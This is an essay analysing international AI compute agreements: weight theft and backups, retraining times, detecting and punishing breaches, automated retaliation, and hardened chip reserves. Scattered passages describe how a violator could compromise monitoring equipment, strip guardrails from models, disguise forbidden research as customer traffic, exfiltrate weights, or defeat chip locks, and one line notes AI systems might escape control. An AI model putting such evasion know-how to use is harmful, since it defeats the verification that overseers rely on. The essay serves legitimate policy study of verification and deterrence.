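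Attackers have since improved. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page summarises an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The model was given Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, and it produced working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. The result suggests that skilled intrusion is no longer scarce or expensive, although the test targeted a browser, not a guarded store of weights.

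A backup is easier to guard than a model in daily use. RAND assumed that companies have to keep their models online for customers, which limits how far they can isolate them. Nobody needs to use a backup until the original is gone, so the backup can stay encrypted and offline, with the key stored elsewhere. For backups, the 2 percent in the table might be much lower, in which case the owner could safely keep more copies.

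How many copies a state should keep also depends on its position. A state far ahead of its rival has a lot to lose from theft, because the stolen model would raise the rival's fallback value. A state level with its rival loses less from theft and should worry more about whether its copies would survive a strike. Plan A would bring the two sides closer by publishing training code while keeping weights secret. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, estimates that 90 percent of model weights would still be safe from secret projects under this open arrangement, and 99.9 percent if researchers and auditors worked in long-term isolation. It also estimates that 38 percent of all progress in AI capabilities would leak under the open arrangement, about 5 points of it through stolen weights and the rest through published algorithms and data.

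### Chips without weights

If an attacker eliminated every copy of the weights but left the chips intact, the victim could train the model again. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-5 and that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, though it labels both figures speculative. At half of an H100's maximum 8-bit speed, the final training runs would take the following times.

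| Model | 100,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8 days | 11 weeks |
| Grok 4 | 58 days | 19 months |

These are minimum times, because real runs suffer breakdowns and restarts, and developers then need time to test the result. But the victim would not have to repeat the research behind the model, which usually costs far more than the final run. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final run of its V3 model, excluding earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. The two sums aren't directly comparable, because hardware serves many projects, but the gap between them is a rough indication of how much work a victim could skip if its staff remembered what they had learned.

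Staff would probably remember most of the methods, though strict secrecy would make it harder to rely on their memory. At the highest security level that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define, nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, so losing one team could leave a gap that no one else knew how to fill. The same could happen if AI systems did most of the research, since the remaining staff might never have understood the methods in detail.

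To retrain a model, the victim would also need the training data. According to rumours cited by RAND, GPT-4's training data came to more than 10 terabytes, so a state could store data and code alongside its weights at little extra cost. If the data were lost too, the state could collect or buy much of it again, since developers get a lot of it from public sources and commercial suppliers. If algorithms kept improving at the historical rate, a model that took 58 days to train would take about 19 days a year later.

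While it retrained, the victim could use an open model, whose weights anyone can download. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. The gap on its capabilities index was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The real lag may be longer, since *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may exaggerate the gap because some companies host open models poorly. In October Epoch AI put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months.

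Chinese companies make many of the leading open models, including GLM and Kimi. An American government that had just suffered a Chinese attack might not trust these models with military work. A compute agreement could also make open models a worse substitute over time. If governments let closed models improve but stopped developers from releasing new weights, the gap between the two would grow every year.

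These figures suggest that a state with 100,000 working H100s and its staff intact could recover from the loss of its weights in months. In the earlier worked example, the attacker gained 10 over ten years and lost 8 by striking. If destroying only the weights improved its terms for six months, it would gain 0.5 at the same rate. A government would go to war for that gain only if it expected those six months to decide the competition.

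A secret attack on the weights could do more harm if the agreement stayed in force. GPT-5's estimated training compute is 66 times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty. A party that lost models of that size in an apparent accident could not legally retrain them, while the other party would keep its own. The victim would need an exemption from a council, and the suspected attacker would have to agree to it. Good backups therefore matter more to a state that complies with such an agreement than to one already racing to develop AI.

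### Weights without chips

If an attack destroys nearly all of a state's chips but the weights survive, the state could still run its best model on one small cluster, because running a model takes far less compute than training one. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them can hold a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter, with some room to spare. Sixteen H100-equivalents is also the largest cluster that MIRI's draft would let anyone keep undeclared.

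A country that still had a model's weights but had lost most of its chips could do little with them. If each copy of the model needed 16 chips, a country with a million H100s could run 62,500 copies at once. If an attack left it with a thousand H100s, it could run only 62. It might use those for planning or for its most important military work, but it could no longer supply an economy or run thousands of automated researchers. It would also take much longer to train a successor on so few chips.

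Hidden chips would make the weights more useful. A member of the Plan A team estimates that a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's compute. If the world had 20 million H100-equivalents, that would be 100,000, enough to run 6,250 copies. Chips held in a protected reserve could run more. Plan A also considers putting weights in the reserve, preferably those of models that are safer but need more compute. It suggests chips with such a model's weights built in, which could run nothing else. Inspectors could count these chips, unlike copies of a file.

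A state could also send its weights to an ally that still had datacenters. The transfer would take minutes or hours, while moving or replacing chips would take months. An attacker trying to reduce its rival's fallback value would therefore have to account for the compute of any country willing to help, and might have to threaten or attack that country too.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that weights provide an immediate capability, while knowledge of methods helps a developer build successive generations of models. But that knowledge is of little use without compute, data and skilled engineers.

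### Moving weights out before retaliation

A state that planned to break the agreement could prepare to lose its own datacenters by copying its new weights and methods elsewhere, like the violator in Forethought's footnote. If the other side takes several days to notice, the violator may have copied the datacenters' most valuable products before they are destroyed. Both sides would then have lost their exposed compute, but the violator would start rebuilding with better models and algorithms.

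Inspectors have some chance of preventing this because the file is so large. RAND suggested physical limits on how fast data can leave a network that contains weights. At one megabyte per second, sending out two terabytes would take 23 days. If a collapse in 2040 set off an intelligence explosion lasting 14 hours, the duration implied by Forethought's figures, the violator could send out about 50 gigabytes in that time, or 2.5 percent of the model. Inspectors would also have to stop anyone from carrying a drive out of the building. The limit would suit research sites better than datacenters serving millions of customers, which need much faster connections.

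A limit on outgoing data strict enough to keep weights inside a datacenter would still let training methods out. A few pages describing a new technique take up a few thousand bytes, and a researcher could remember them, so a violator could lose every new model and still know how to make another. The limit would also keep a law-abiding state from moving its latest weights to safety in time if it were warned of an attack. Such a state would need to have placed backups outside the datacenter beforehand, with the inspectors' knowledge.

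Under Plan A, weights stored at foreign sites could also be captured. The Chinese army could reach American weights in Mongolia, and if staff there destroyed the chips but left the storage intact, China would get the models. Encryption would make this easier to prevent, because staff could make every drive on the site unreadable by erasing the key. The United States would need another copy of the weights and another key at home, or erasing the key would destroy its own model.

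How much of a lead the violator kept would depend on what it could run afterwards. If both sides were left with equal stocks of chips and the violator's new algorithms were three times as efficient, each of its chips would do as much as three of its rival's. But a model produced by a very large datacenter might be very large too. One with 100 trillion parameters would need about 1,250 H100s just to hold a single copy at one byte per parameter. Forethought recommends favouring algorithms that work only at large scale, and designing approved hardware and software so that the software runs badly elsewhere. This is meant to keep leaked methods from helping secret projects, but the same measures would reduce what a violator gained by copying its work out.

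Nobody could verify that the violator had deleted the new models, so a later agreement might require it to share them instead. The other side could run a shared model to check that it worked. Sharing would bring the two states closer to equality, but both would then have a model the original agreement was meant to prevent.

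## Whether the attacked side detects the breach and retaliates

Before breaking a compute agreement, a government has to guess how the other side will respond. To punish the breach, the other side must notice it, agree that it is a breach, decide to retaliate, and act while it still has the means. If each step had an independent 90 percent chance of success, the chance of punishment would be 66 percent, and at 80 percent per step it would be only 41 percent. A state hoping for a lasting monopoly on superintelligence might accept either risk.

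A party that secretly resumes forbidden AI development is punished only if the other side finds out and chooses to retaliate. If a party instead begins by striking the other side's datacenters, the breach is obvious, but the strike may leave the attacked side unable to retaliate.

Forethought is mainly concerned with secret development and raises three challenges for MACD. Governments would have to detect a violation quickly and reliably, destroy the violator's compute before it could defend its sites, and be willing to do this even though they would lose their own datacenters. The third challenge worries Forethought most.

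### Noticing a secret breach

Under Plan A, research datacenters would publish live logs of their activity. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo compares this with monthly visits by government auditors. After each visit, a company would know it had a month until the next one, and it might persuade the auditors that a dangerous project was harmless safety research. Rival companies reading live logs would have the expertise to see through such a claim and a motive to complain. Kokotajlo expects someone would notice a worrying project about as fast as possible.

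Detecting a breach from the logs assumes that nobody has tampered with them. Forethought warns that a violator could compromise the monitoring equipment, perhaps by using millions of AI systems as capable as human experts to search it for weaknesses. It suggests building guardrails into AI systems worldwide to block such work, but acknowledges that the people who strengthen the monitoring would need to study the same weaknesses. A state that had already decided to cheat could also remove the guardrails from its own models. Datacenters that serve customers would stay private under Plan A, so a violator might also try to disguise research as customer traffic.

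Detection also has to leave time for a response. If monitors take a day to find a breach, governments deliberate for three days, and destroying the datacenters takes one more, the whole response takes five days. In the 15-day intelligence explosion estimated earlier for the start of 2033, the violator would lose its datacenters a third of the way through. The 14-hour explosion estimated for 2040 would end before monitors found the breach, but if it took 23 days, as the slower estimate for that year has it, a five-day response would still be in time.

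Researchers also disagree about how long an explosion would take without the extra compute. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say most projections have fully automated AI research taking months to years to reach superintelligence. They think this would give rivals plenty of time to disrupt the research. David Abecassis, one of those critics, thinks reaching superintelligence could take days to weeks. Even if Hendrycks and Khoja are right about a race without an agreement, Plan A's growing stock of compute could shorten a six-month explosion to about a week by 2033 and seven hours by 2040.

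Without an agreement, governments would have to rely on spies and satellites. Jason Ross Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, points out that chips and datacenters are poor guides to progress because a new algorithm or model design can matter as much. The release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 surprised senior American officials, and possibly the intelligence agencies too. Declarations and resident inspectors would fill many of the gaps Arnold describes, but they would not reveal an algorithm that a violator had discovered in secret and not yet run.

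### Agreeing that it is a breach

Nuclear powers have radar that can detect an incoming attack, and each side knows that the other has it. In the discussion beneath *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the critic asks how well nuclear deterrence would work if the warning came from a panel of quarrelsome experts who concluded that missiles might have been launched. He thinks warnings about dangerous AI would be more like that. Governments considering the deal would therefore doubt that anyone would use MACD to stop an intelligence explosion, and worry more that someone would use it for another reason, such as an unstable president's whim.

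A violator could also advance in steps too small to justify a response, which Wildeford and Delaney call a "salami slicing problem" in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. A state either launches a nuclear missile or doesn't, but it can approach superintelligence gradually, without any single advance that clearly warrants an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that one red line is clear enough, namely a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation with no human involvement. They add that red lines need not be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence that the vague threat worked, because rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. The Volt Typhoon hackers, for example, were apparently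 saving their access for a war. The line on automated research may also be less clear than it sounds, since companies could hand over research to AI one task at a time.

A compute agreement can replace some of these judgements with numerical limits. For example, a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP would plainly violate MIRI's draft. Plan A relies more on judgement and has no procedure for settling disagreements. The critic asks whether the plan is to have regular crises like the Cuban Missile Crisis. He doubts that the omission is an oversight, because a procedure that suited Washington would probably not suit Beijing, and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

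Daley argues that the parties should agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences will be. He recommends monitoring during training, a rapid way to challenge suspicious activity, and graduated consequences such as extra inspections or the loss of access to each other's markets. These measures would give governments options between complaining and destroying datacenters. Governments would also have less to argue about in a crisis because they would already have debated the rules.

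Officials would still argue about the evidence of a breach. Daley recalls the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban, when Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but the two figures reflected how much doubt each government would accept rather than any seismological finding. Opponents of a ban also stressed that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, which was possible in principle but depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. After an alleged breach of a compute agreement, people who feared losing their datacenters could stress every innocent explanation in the same way.

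Some breaches would be open but ambiguous. Russia suspended New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. Astral Codex Ten cites this as a precedent for how a deal on AI might collapse. If a party to Plan A suspended inspections, the other side could no longer monitor that party's datacenters, which is one of the situations MACD is meant for. But few governments would wreck both economies over what might be a diplomatic protest. A violator could exploit this reluctance by suspending inspections over an unrelated quarrel and resuming forbidden work while the others debated what the suspension meant.

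### Deciding to punish it

Suppose China learns for certain that the United States has begun a secret intelligence explosion. If China carries out MACD, both countries lose their exposed datacenters, which they would keep if China joined the race instead. Forethought notes that the economic damage from MACD would be certain, enormous and immediate.

Forethought finds the comparison with nuclear deterrence discouraging. The United States does not launch a nuclear attack on Russia because it knows that Russia would reply in kind. By the same logic, China would leave American datacenters alone because it knew that the United States would retaliate by destroying China's. Nuclear deterrence relies on this fear to prevent an attack, but under MACD the fear would prevent the punishment on which the agreement depends.

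Punishment might not save China from losing the race either. The United States would already be ahead, and might have copied its new weights and algorithms out of the datacenters. Forethought also calculates that MACD would reduce China's compute from about half of America's to a tenth of America's, because of the compute each side would hold in reserve. A Chinese threat to carry out MACD would therefore be harder to believe than an American one.

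A rough formula shows what the decision depends on. Suppose punishment would cost the punisher E, because it would lose its own datacenters in return, and domination by the violator would cost it D. Let q be the chance that the violator would achieve domination if nobody intervened, and s the chance that destroying its datacenters would prevent this. Punishment is then worthwhile when

s × q × D > E.

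In this example, D is 100 and s is 80 percent. If losing its datacenters would do the punisher 10 units of harm, as it might in the deal's early years, it should act once it puts q above 12.5 percent. If the economy came to depend on AI so heavily that the harm rose to 50, q would have to exceed 62.5 percent. If the violator had also copied its models elsewhere, and s fell to 40 percent, punishment wouldn't be justified even if the punisher were certain of the danger. Under Plan A, the harm to the punisher would grow over the same years in which its time to decide shrank.

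Politics could raise the threshold for retaliation further. MACD depends on both governments remaining convinced that a fast intelligence explosion would be unacceptably dangerous, but presidents change and public support for a slowdown could fade. Forethought points out that Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its chips, and expects far greater pressure against destroying factories, robots and datacenters.

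In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) point out that the other parties to the Versailles treaty knew Germany was breaching it but lacked the political will to punish it. They conclude that the United States should reject AI arms control and deny China the technology instead. Their example shows that detection is not enough, but it also supports designing punishments that do less harm to the punisher. Carrying out MACD would damage the punisher's own economy so much that a government might well hesitate even if it had more resolve than the democracies of the 1930s.

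Kokotajlo accepts that governments might hesitate. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he imagines a new American president who favours rapid AI development, and companies that have made real progress on safety and believe they can reach superintelligence safely. Other countries are not convinced but think things will probably turn out fine. They might be "too chicken" to blow up the datacenters, and the United States would call their bluff. Kokotajlo considers even this outcome better than the present course, because everyone would have had several more years to study the risks. He thinks governments would act despite the consequences if the danger looked bad enough.

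His defence is a reasonable case for having a deal, but it concedes much to Forethought on deterrence. If governments will punish only breaches that terrify them, a violator can get away with those that merely worry them, and the real limit on AI development will be looser than the one in the agreement. The violator could also time a breach for when its rival would be least willing to accept another economic shock, such as just after an election or during a recession.

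### The debate over MAIM's credibility

The same doubts apply to MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work and argue that MAIM lacks some of them and may lack the others. A compute agreement would supply part of what is missing. The last column of the table gives a rough assessment of how much.

| What nuclear deterrence relies on | MAIM, according to Wildeford and Delaney | A compute agreement with MACD |
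|---|---|---|
| An unmistakable red line | Missing | Clear for training limits and chip counts, unclear for dangerous research |
| Warning of an attack | Rivals may hide AI projects or misjudge them | Good for declared chips, poor for hidden ones |
| Knowledge of who attacked | Attackers can disguise themselves | Clear for missiles and withheld messages, less so for cyberattacks |
| Means of reply that survive | Uncertain | Likely for withheld messages, uncertain for troops |
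| A reply that works | Uncertain, since the target can rebuild or move | Likely, unless the violator has disabled its locks or copied out its models |
| Weapons that stay under control | Uncertain, since AI systems might escape | The same danger |
| A shared understanding of all this | Missing so far | Likely at signing, less certain after changes of government |

Hendrycks and Khoja object that this is the wrong test. Under MAIM, a state sabotages a rival's project because it feels threatened, without waiting to be attacked. They compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Such sabotage does not require a force that can survive a first strike, and it can discourage a project even if nobody knows who carried it out. They also argue that nuclear deterrence has lasted even when its supposed requirements were strained.

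This answers much of the criticism when the aim is to stop a secret project. It does little to show that deterrence would prevent an opening strike made to improve the attacker's bargaining position. The expectation of retaliation restrains that attacker, which is not reacting to a dangerous project. Deterrence then depends heavily on whether the victim knows who is responsible and can still retaliate.

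Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raise a separate objection. They argue that a state loses its AI project whether it gives the project up under threat or carries on and is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat still helps, because a determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions. MACD answers the objection more directly. A state that complied would keep its datacenters and the income from them, while a violator would lose both, provided the other side carried out the punishment.

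Arnold is more worried about sabotage by mistake. American intelligence might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was close to a breakthrough, when China was only preparing a national cloud service. A government with such evidence could attack at once, or wait for better evidence and risk permanent domination if its suspicion was correct. Its rival would know about this pressure and might attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence, not MAIM. They want governments to discuss their red lines and verify each other's activities. A compute agreement would include much of this, but a party planning to break it would have a strong reason to corrupt the information first.

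### Automating the response

To overcome hesitation, Forethought suggests that as the stock of compute grows, governments could program highly reliable AI systems to bomb datacenters without human approval if the systems detect a violation. The response would be fast, and a violator could no longer count on a frightened president or a lobbying campaign to prevent it, so a system that worked would probably never have to act.

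A retaliation system that mistook innocent activity for a violation could destroy much of two economies. Suppose each country's system has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of making this mistake. Over ten years, the chance of at least one false alarm between them would be 52 percent. To reduce that to 1 percent, each system would have to average no more than one false alarm in about 2,000 years. Engineers could run simulations and drills, but experience during the life of the agreement could not confirm that the systems were that reliable.

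Because real violations would be rare, false alarms could easily outnumber them. At the same error rate, a system would raise 3.65 false alarms per century on average. If the monitored country committed a violation once every 50 years and the system caught 90 percent of these, it would raise 1.8 true alarms per century, so about two-thirds of all alarms would be false.

An attacker could also exploit an automatic system. A state that expected to suffer less than its rival if both sides lost their datacenters could feed the system false evidence and blame the result on a malfunction. A third country could do the same. The system could act only on rules that a machine can check, such as a limit on training compute. It couldn't settle a disagreement among experts about whether a new kind of learning algorithm was dangerous. Governments that had signed the agreement because they didn't trust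 advanced AI might also object to letting it control bombers.

A safer version would automate only the step that governments can reverse. The system would stop sending continue messages when it detected a violation, and people would decide whether to go further. A false alarm might then mean hours of lost output, which would still be serious in an economy that ran on AI, but the chips would survive. If the suspect's datacenters kept drawing full power after the messages expired, that would be strong evidence of tampering with the locks. Leaders would then have better grounds for ordering physical destruction, though they might have only hours to do it. Inspectors could also test the locks before a crisis by withholding messages from a few chips at random.

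### When the breach is an attack

An opening strike would leave little doubt that someone had broken the agreement, because fires at dozens of datacenters have few innocent explanations. A cyberattack would leave more room for doubt, and Wildeford and Delaney expect advanced AI to add to that doubt by imitating another country's coding style and communications. An attacker that wanted a new bargain would have to identify itself eventually, but it might wait until the victim had lost its best chance to retaliate.

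Even an attacker that acted openly could claim that its strike enforced the agreement against a secret project. The victim would know whether it had such a project, but its allies might not, and they could hesitate to impose sanctions while inspectors searched the ruins for evidence.

The victim would have far less reason to hesitate than a government that had only caught a rival cheating. Its exposed datacenters would already be gone, so it could not lose them by retaliating, and E would be much smaller. Retaliation would also help it in the talks that followed. In the worked example, retaliation that reduced the rival's fallback value from 5 to 0 would raise the leader's share from 55 to 57.5, so it would be worthwhile if the leader lost less than 2.5 by carrying it out.

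The rival could try to deter the leader from retaliating by destroying only half of the leader's datacenters and threatening the rest, but it would also gain less. If the half-strike lowered the leader's fallback value by 12.5 instead of 25, and the rival's own by 2.5 instead of 5, the rival's share would rise by 5. The rival would then lose by attacking unless its losses from sanctions, lost trust and other consequences fell from the original 8 to below 5. Sanctions and lost trust might be almost as damaging after a strike on twenty datacenters as after one on forty.

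Whether the victim could still retaliate depends on how it planned to do so. Troops and bombers need bases, communications and orders, all of which a surprise attack can disrupt. Retaliation by withholding the messages that keep the attacker's chips running is much harder to prevent, because a locked chip shuts down when no message arrives, whatever the reason. An attacker that destroyed the victim's transmitters, or killed the officials in charge of them, would shut down its own chips. To avoid this, it would have to defeat the locks, forge the messages or store up valid ones in advance. The chips would shut down without any decision by the victim's leaders, so their hesitation would not help the attacker.

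The attacker's chips would keep running until their last messages expired. If each message lasted a week, the attacker could have up to seven days of computing after the strike, 12 times the 14 hours that an intelligence explosion might take in 2040. Messages that lasted an hour would limit the attacker to at most an hour.

The physical method needs more preparation. Forethought expects a violator to be ready to disrupt its opponent's military operations, and the opponent's forces near its foreign datacenters would be natural early targets. The victim could disperse those forces, keep their command systems off the exposed datacenters, and give local commanders advance orders to follow if they lost contact with the capital. Such orders would make retaliation more certain, but a junior officer might have to judge whether the loss of contact meant war or a satellite failure.

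### Retaliation beyond compute

A victim that couldn't reach the attacker's datacenters could still retaliate by other means. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo mentions tariffs, tighter controls and exclusion from the Olympics for disputes too small to justify MACD. Daley suggests suspending access to each other's markets. After an attack on dozens of datacenters, the victim would probably go much further, and so might other countries that had lost the services those datacenters provided.

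Economic penalties work slowly and also hurt the country that imposes them. But governments can apply them in stages and lift them in return for concessions, so they would give the victim something to trade in the new talks when it had lost much of its other leverage. An attacker that hoped for quick negotiations would have to expect the victim to demand concessions before lifting sanctions.

Military retaliation could lead to nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They expect a missile attack on a datacenter to be even more dangerous, and think Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Such declarations don't bind a president, and a US threat to start a nuclear war over an attack that killed few people might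 not be credible. But fighting could escalate unintentionally, particularly if the strike also damaged systems the victim's armed forces relied on.

In the worked example, the attacker's loss of 8 from a strike did not include the risk of nuclear war. If such a war would mean a loss of 1,000 for the attacker on the same scale, ten times the value of the whole agreement, a 0.2 percent chance of causing one would cancel the strike's net gain of 2. A government that believed it was about to be permanently dominated could rationally accept a much larger chance, but one that only wanted a better share of the next agreement would have to be almost certain that the victim would not escalate.

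## How hardened compute reserves change the outcome

A state can make a strike less rewarding for its rival by keeping some chips where an attack is unlikely to reach them. These chips form a hardened compute reserve, which Plan A calls cold storage. They stay switched off while the agreement holds, and the owner turns them on if it collapses. A state that had lost its datacenters would still have the reserve if new talks failed.

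### What a usable reserve needs

Stored chips are useless without power, cooling and people to run them. Nvidia sells H100s in servers of eight, each weighing about 130 kilograms and drawing up to 10.2 kilowatts. A reserve of 100,000 H100s would consist of 12,500 servers weighing about 1,600 tonnes, which would fit in a few warehouses or a large tunnel. Running them would take up to about 128 megawatts, plus power for cooling, because nearly all of that electricity turns into heat.

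The owner would also need network equipment, spare parts, and a copy of the model weights with the key to decrypt it. Staff at the exposed datacenters might die in the attack, so the reserve would need a separate crew that had practised starting the machines.

Burial, dispersal and concealment can all protect the chips, but each has a drawback. A deep tunnel resists bombs, but satellites can watch a state dig it, and power and heat still have to pass through the surface. Dispersal gives the attacker more sites to hit. If the attacker had a 90 percent chance of destroying any one site, a state with a single site would most likely lose everything, while a state with ten would have a 65 percent chance of keeping at least one, though it would still expect to lose nine-tenths of its reserve. Scattered chips are also harder to use for training a large model. Concealment is cheap, but it fails completely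 once a spy finds the site, and it conflicts with inspection.

A very large reserve could survive underground but couldn't run there. In Plan A's scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. If the United States stored 80 percent of them, running those 160 million H100-equivalents in Nvidia's H100 servers would take about 204 gigawatts, roughly two-fifths of the country's average electricity consumption in 2024. Chips four times as efficient would still need 51 gigawatts. A reserve of this size would be a stock of replacement parts that the owner would have to install in datacenters above ground, where the attacker could hit them again.

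Bringing the reserve into use would take months. That would be far too late if the attacker still had its own datacenters and could complete an intelligence explosion in 14 hours (the faster estimate for 2040). A smaller reserve with its own generators could start within hours, so it may make sense to keep some chips ready to run and store the rest more cheaply.

### What Plan A sets aside

Forethought reports that in Plan A's scenario, the United States has 35 percent of the world's operating compute in 2040, China has 20 percent, and all other countries together have 45 percent. But the United States holds 80 percent of the reserves, China 8 percent and the others 12 percent, matching what Forethought calls their "pre-deal levels".

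These figures are shares, so they don't show how many chips the reserves contain. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo describes a collapse in which the two sides destroy the compute and "go back to where things were in 2029". That suggests the reserves are about as large as the whole pre-deal stock. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* says only that the reserves are in proportion to the balance of power before the deal, so they could be any size.

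If the world's compute grows 10,000-fold between 2030 and 2040, a reserve equal to the 2030 stock would fall below 10 units for every 100 units of operating compute around the middle of 2031, and to 0.01 for every 100 by 2040. To maintain 10 per 100 until 2040, governments would have to keep adding chips.

### Four outcomes of an attack

Suppose the world has 100 units of operating compute and 10 in reserve, divided among countries according to Forethought's shares. The United States has 35 units operating and 8 in reserve, while China has 20 operating and 0.8 in reserve. The table shows what each would have left after different attacks.

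| What happens | United States | China | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement holds | 43 | 20.8 | United States, 2.1 to 1 |
| China destroys US operating compute and loses nothing | 8 | 20.8 | China, 2.6 to 1 |
| Both lose their operating compute | 8 | 0.8 | United States, 10 to 1 |
| Both lose their operating compute, and the United States loses 90 percent of its reserve | 0.8 | 0.8 | Level |
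| China destroys US operating compute and 90 percent of the US reserve, and loses nothing | 0.8 | 20.8 | China, 26 to 1 |

If the United States didn't retaliate, its reserve would leave it with some compute, but China would still lead by 2.6 to 1. Retaliation would instead give the United States a lead of 10 to 1. China would therefore have little to gain from the strike unless it could prevent the retaliation or hit the reserve too.

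The table leaves out the other countries, which have 46.2 units of compute. If only the United States and China lost their datacenters, those countries would have 84 percent of the surviving compute. The United States would have ten times as much compute as China but only 15 percent of the world's total, down from 39 percent. Each side would then need allies with working datacenters, and might threaten countries that helped its opponent.

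### How large a reserve should be

A large enough reserve could offset the strike without any retaliation. Let R be the total reserve, of which the United States holds 0.8R and China 0.08R. After an unanswered Chinese strike, the United States has 0.8R and China has 20 + 0.08R. These are equal when 0.72R = 20, so R is about 28. For a reserve that large, governments would have to keep more than a fifth of the world's chips idle.

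Such a reserve would also defeat much of the purpose of MACD, because it would leave enough compute for a very fast intelligence explosion. The table covers reserves of different sizes in 2040, using the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an explosion five times faster. As before, the baseline is that an explosion would have taken a year with the compute of 2030.

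| Total reserve per 100 of operating compute | Size compared with the 2030 stock | United States and China after an unanswered Chinese strike | Length of an explosion using the whole reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Equal | 0.008 and 20 | 1 year |
| 10 | 1,000 times | 8 and 20.8 | 3 days |
| 28 | 2,800 times | 22.4 and 22.2 | 34 hours |

If a tenfold increase only doubled the speed, the last two explosions would take 46 and 33 days. No single state would hold the whole reserve, but the United States would hold four-fifths of it, so these times would be only slightly longer.

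A reserve equal to the 2030 stock would keep an intelligence explosion slow, as Kokotajlo intends. But if China struck and the United States did not retaliate, the reserve would be of very little use, because China would have 2,500 times as much compute. With reserves of that size, the victim's position would depend entirely on its ability to retaliate.

The hardware freeze that Forethought leans towards would make this choice easier. If operating compute stayed at its 2030 level with the pre-deal shares, China would have 8 of every 100 units in the world instead of 20. The American reserve would offset an unanswered strike when 0.8R = 8 + 0.08R, where R is the total reserve. That makes R about 11, or a ninth of the 2030 stock. On the same estimate, an explosion using that reserve would take more than four years, though better algorithms would shorten that time. Even so, a reserve large enough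 to protect the victim would be far less dangerous than under Plan A's build-up.

### The bargaining example with a reserve

In the worked example, a successful strike lowered the leader's fallback value from 40 to 15 and the rival's from 10 to 5. The rival's share of the agreement rose from 35 to 45, a gain of 10 against a loss of 8 from carrying out the strike.

Suppose a reserve keeps the leader's fallback value at 30 after the strike. The rival's share is then 50 + (5 − 30)/2 = 37.5. It gains only 2.5 from the strike, at a cost of 8, so it ends up 5.5 worse off. A much smaller reserve would also remove the motive. The rival breaks even when the leader's fallback value after the strike is 19, so the reserve has to preserve only 4 of the 25 points the strike would otherwise destroy.

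The result depends on how much the attacker loses by striking. If the rival lost 2 instead of 8, it would still come out slightly ahead against a reserve that kept the leader at 30. MACD is designed to make destroying datacenters nearly bloodless, so agreements of that type may need larger reserves than this example suggests. Nobody knows how many chips would preserve a given fallback value. The first chips to survive would probably be worth the most, since a state could use them to run its best model for its armed forces and most urgent research.

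The reserve can deter a strike even if it might not survive one. If it survives with probability h, the rival's expected gain is 2.5h + 10(1 − h), or 10 − 7.5h. This falls below 8 once h is above about 27 percent. A government that cared only about the average result should therefore leave the datacenters alone if it thought the reserve had even a one-in-three chance of surviving.

Reserves would also affect bargaining when nobody attacked, since under MACD each side's fallback value depends mainly on its reserve. If the leader's reserve is worth 30 to it and the rival's is worth 3, the rival gets 50 + (3 − 30)/2 = 36.5. With equal reserves it would get 50, and that gain of 13.5 is larger than its gain from the successful strike. China would have good reason to bargain hard over reserves when the two governments negotiated the deal, since the relative size of the reserves would influence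 every later dispute.

Kokotajlo treats the American compute advantage as part of a trade. Under Plan A, the United States gives up its lead in algorithms, because companies publish their research, and in return secures some of its lead in compute. He has no firm view on the terms and expects the governments to haggle over them. The 80/8 split would be a large concession by China, but it would matter little as long as both sides expected the agreement to last.

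### When a reserve makes collapse attractive

The reserve that protects the United States from a strike could also tempt it to end the agreement. In the illustration, the United States has about twice as much compute as China while the deal holds and ten times as much after both lose their datacenters. If the other countries lost theirs too, the US share of the world's compute would rise from 39 to 80 percent.

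To do this, the United States would have to give up 35 of its 43 units and the income from them. A government that mainly wanted prosperity would not consider it, but one that feared China was about to overtake it might, especially in the deal's early years, when less of the economy would run on the exposed chips.

The lead might not last, though. Forethought worries that Plan A would leave China much stronger than before the deal, even after MACD. China would again have a tenth as much compute as the United States, but it would have caught up in algorithms and probably in chip technology. The critique *AI 2040* puts the current American lead in model quality at perhaps eight months. If that lead came entirely from algorithms, and algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, it would roughly double the American compute advantage. The effective advantage would then fall from 21 to 1 before the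 deal to 10 to 1 after its collapse.

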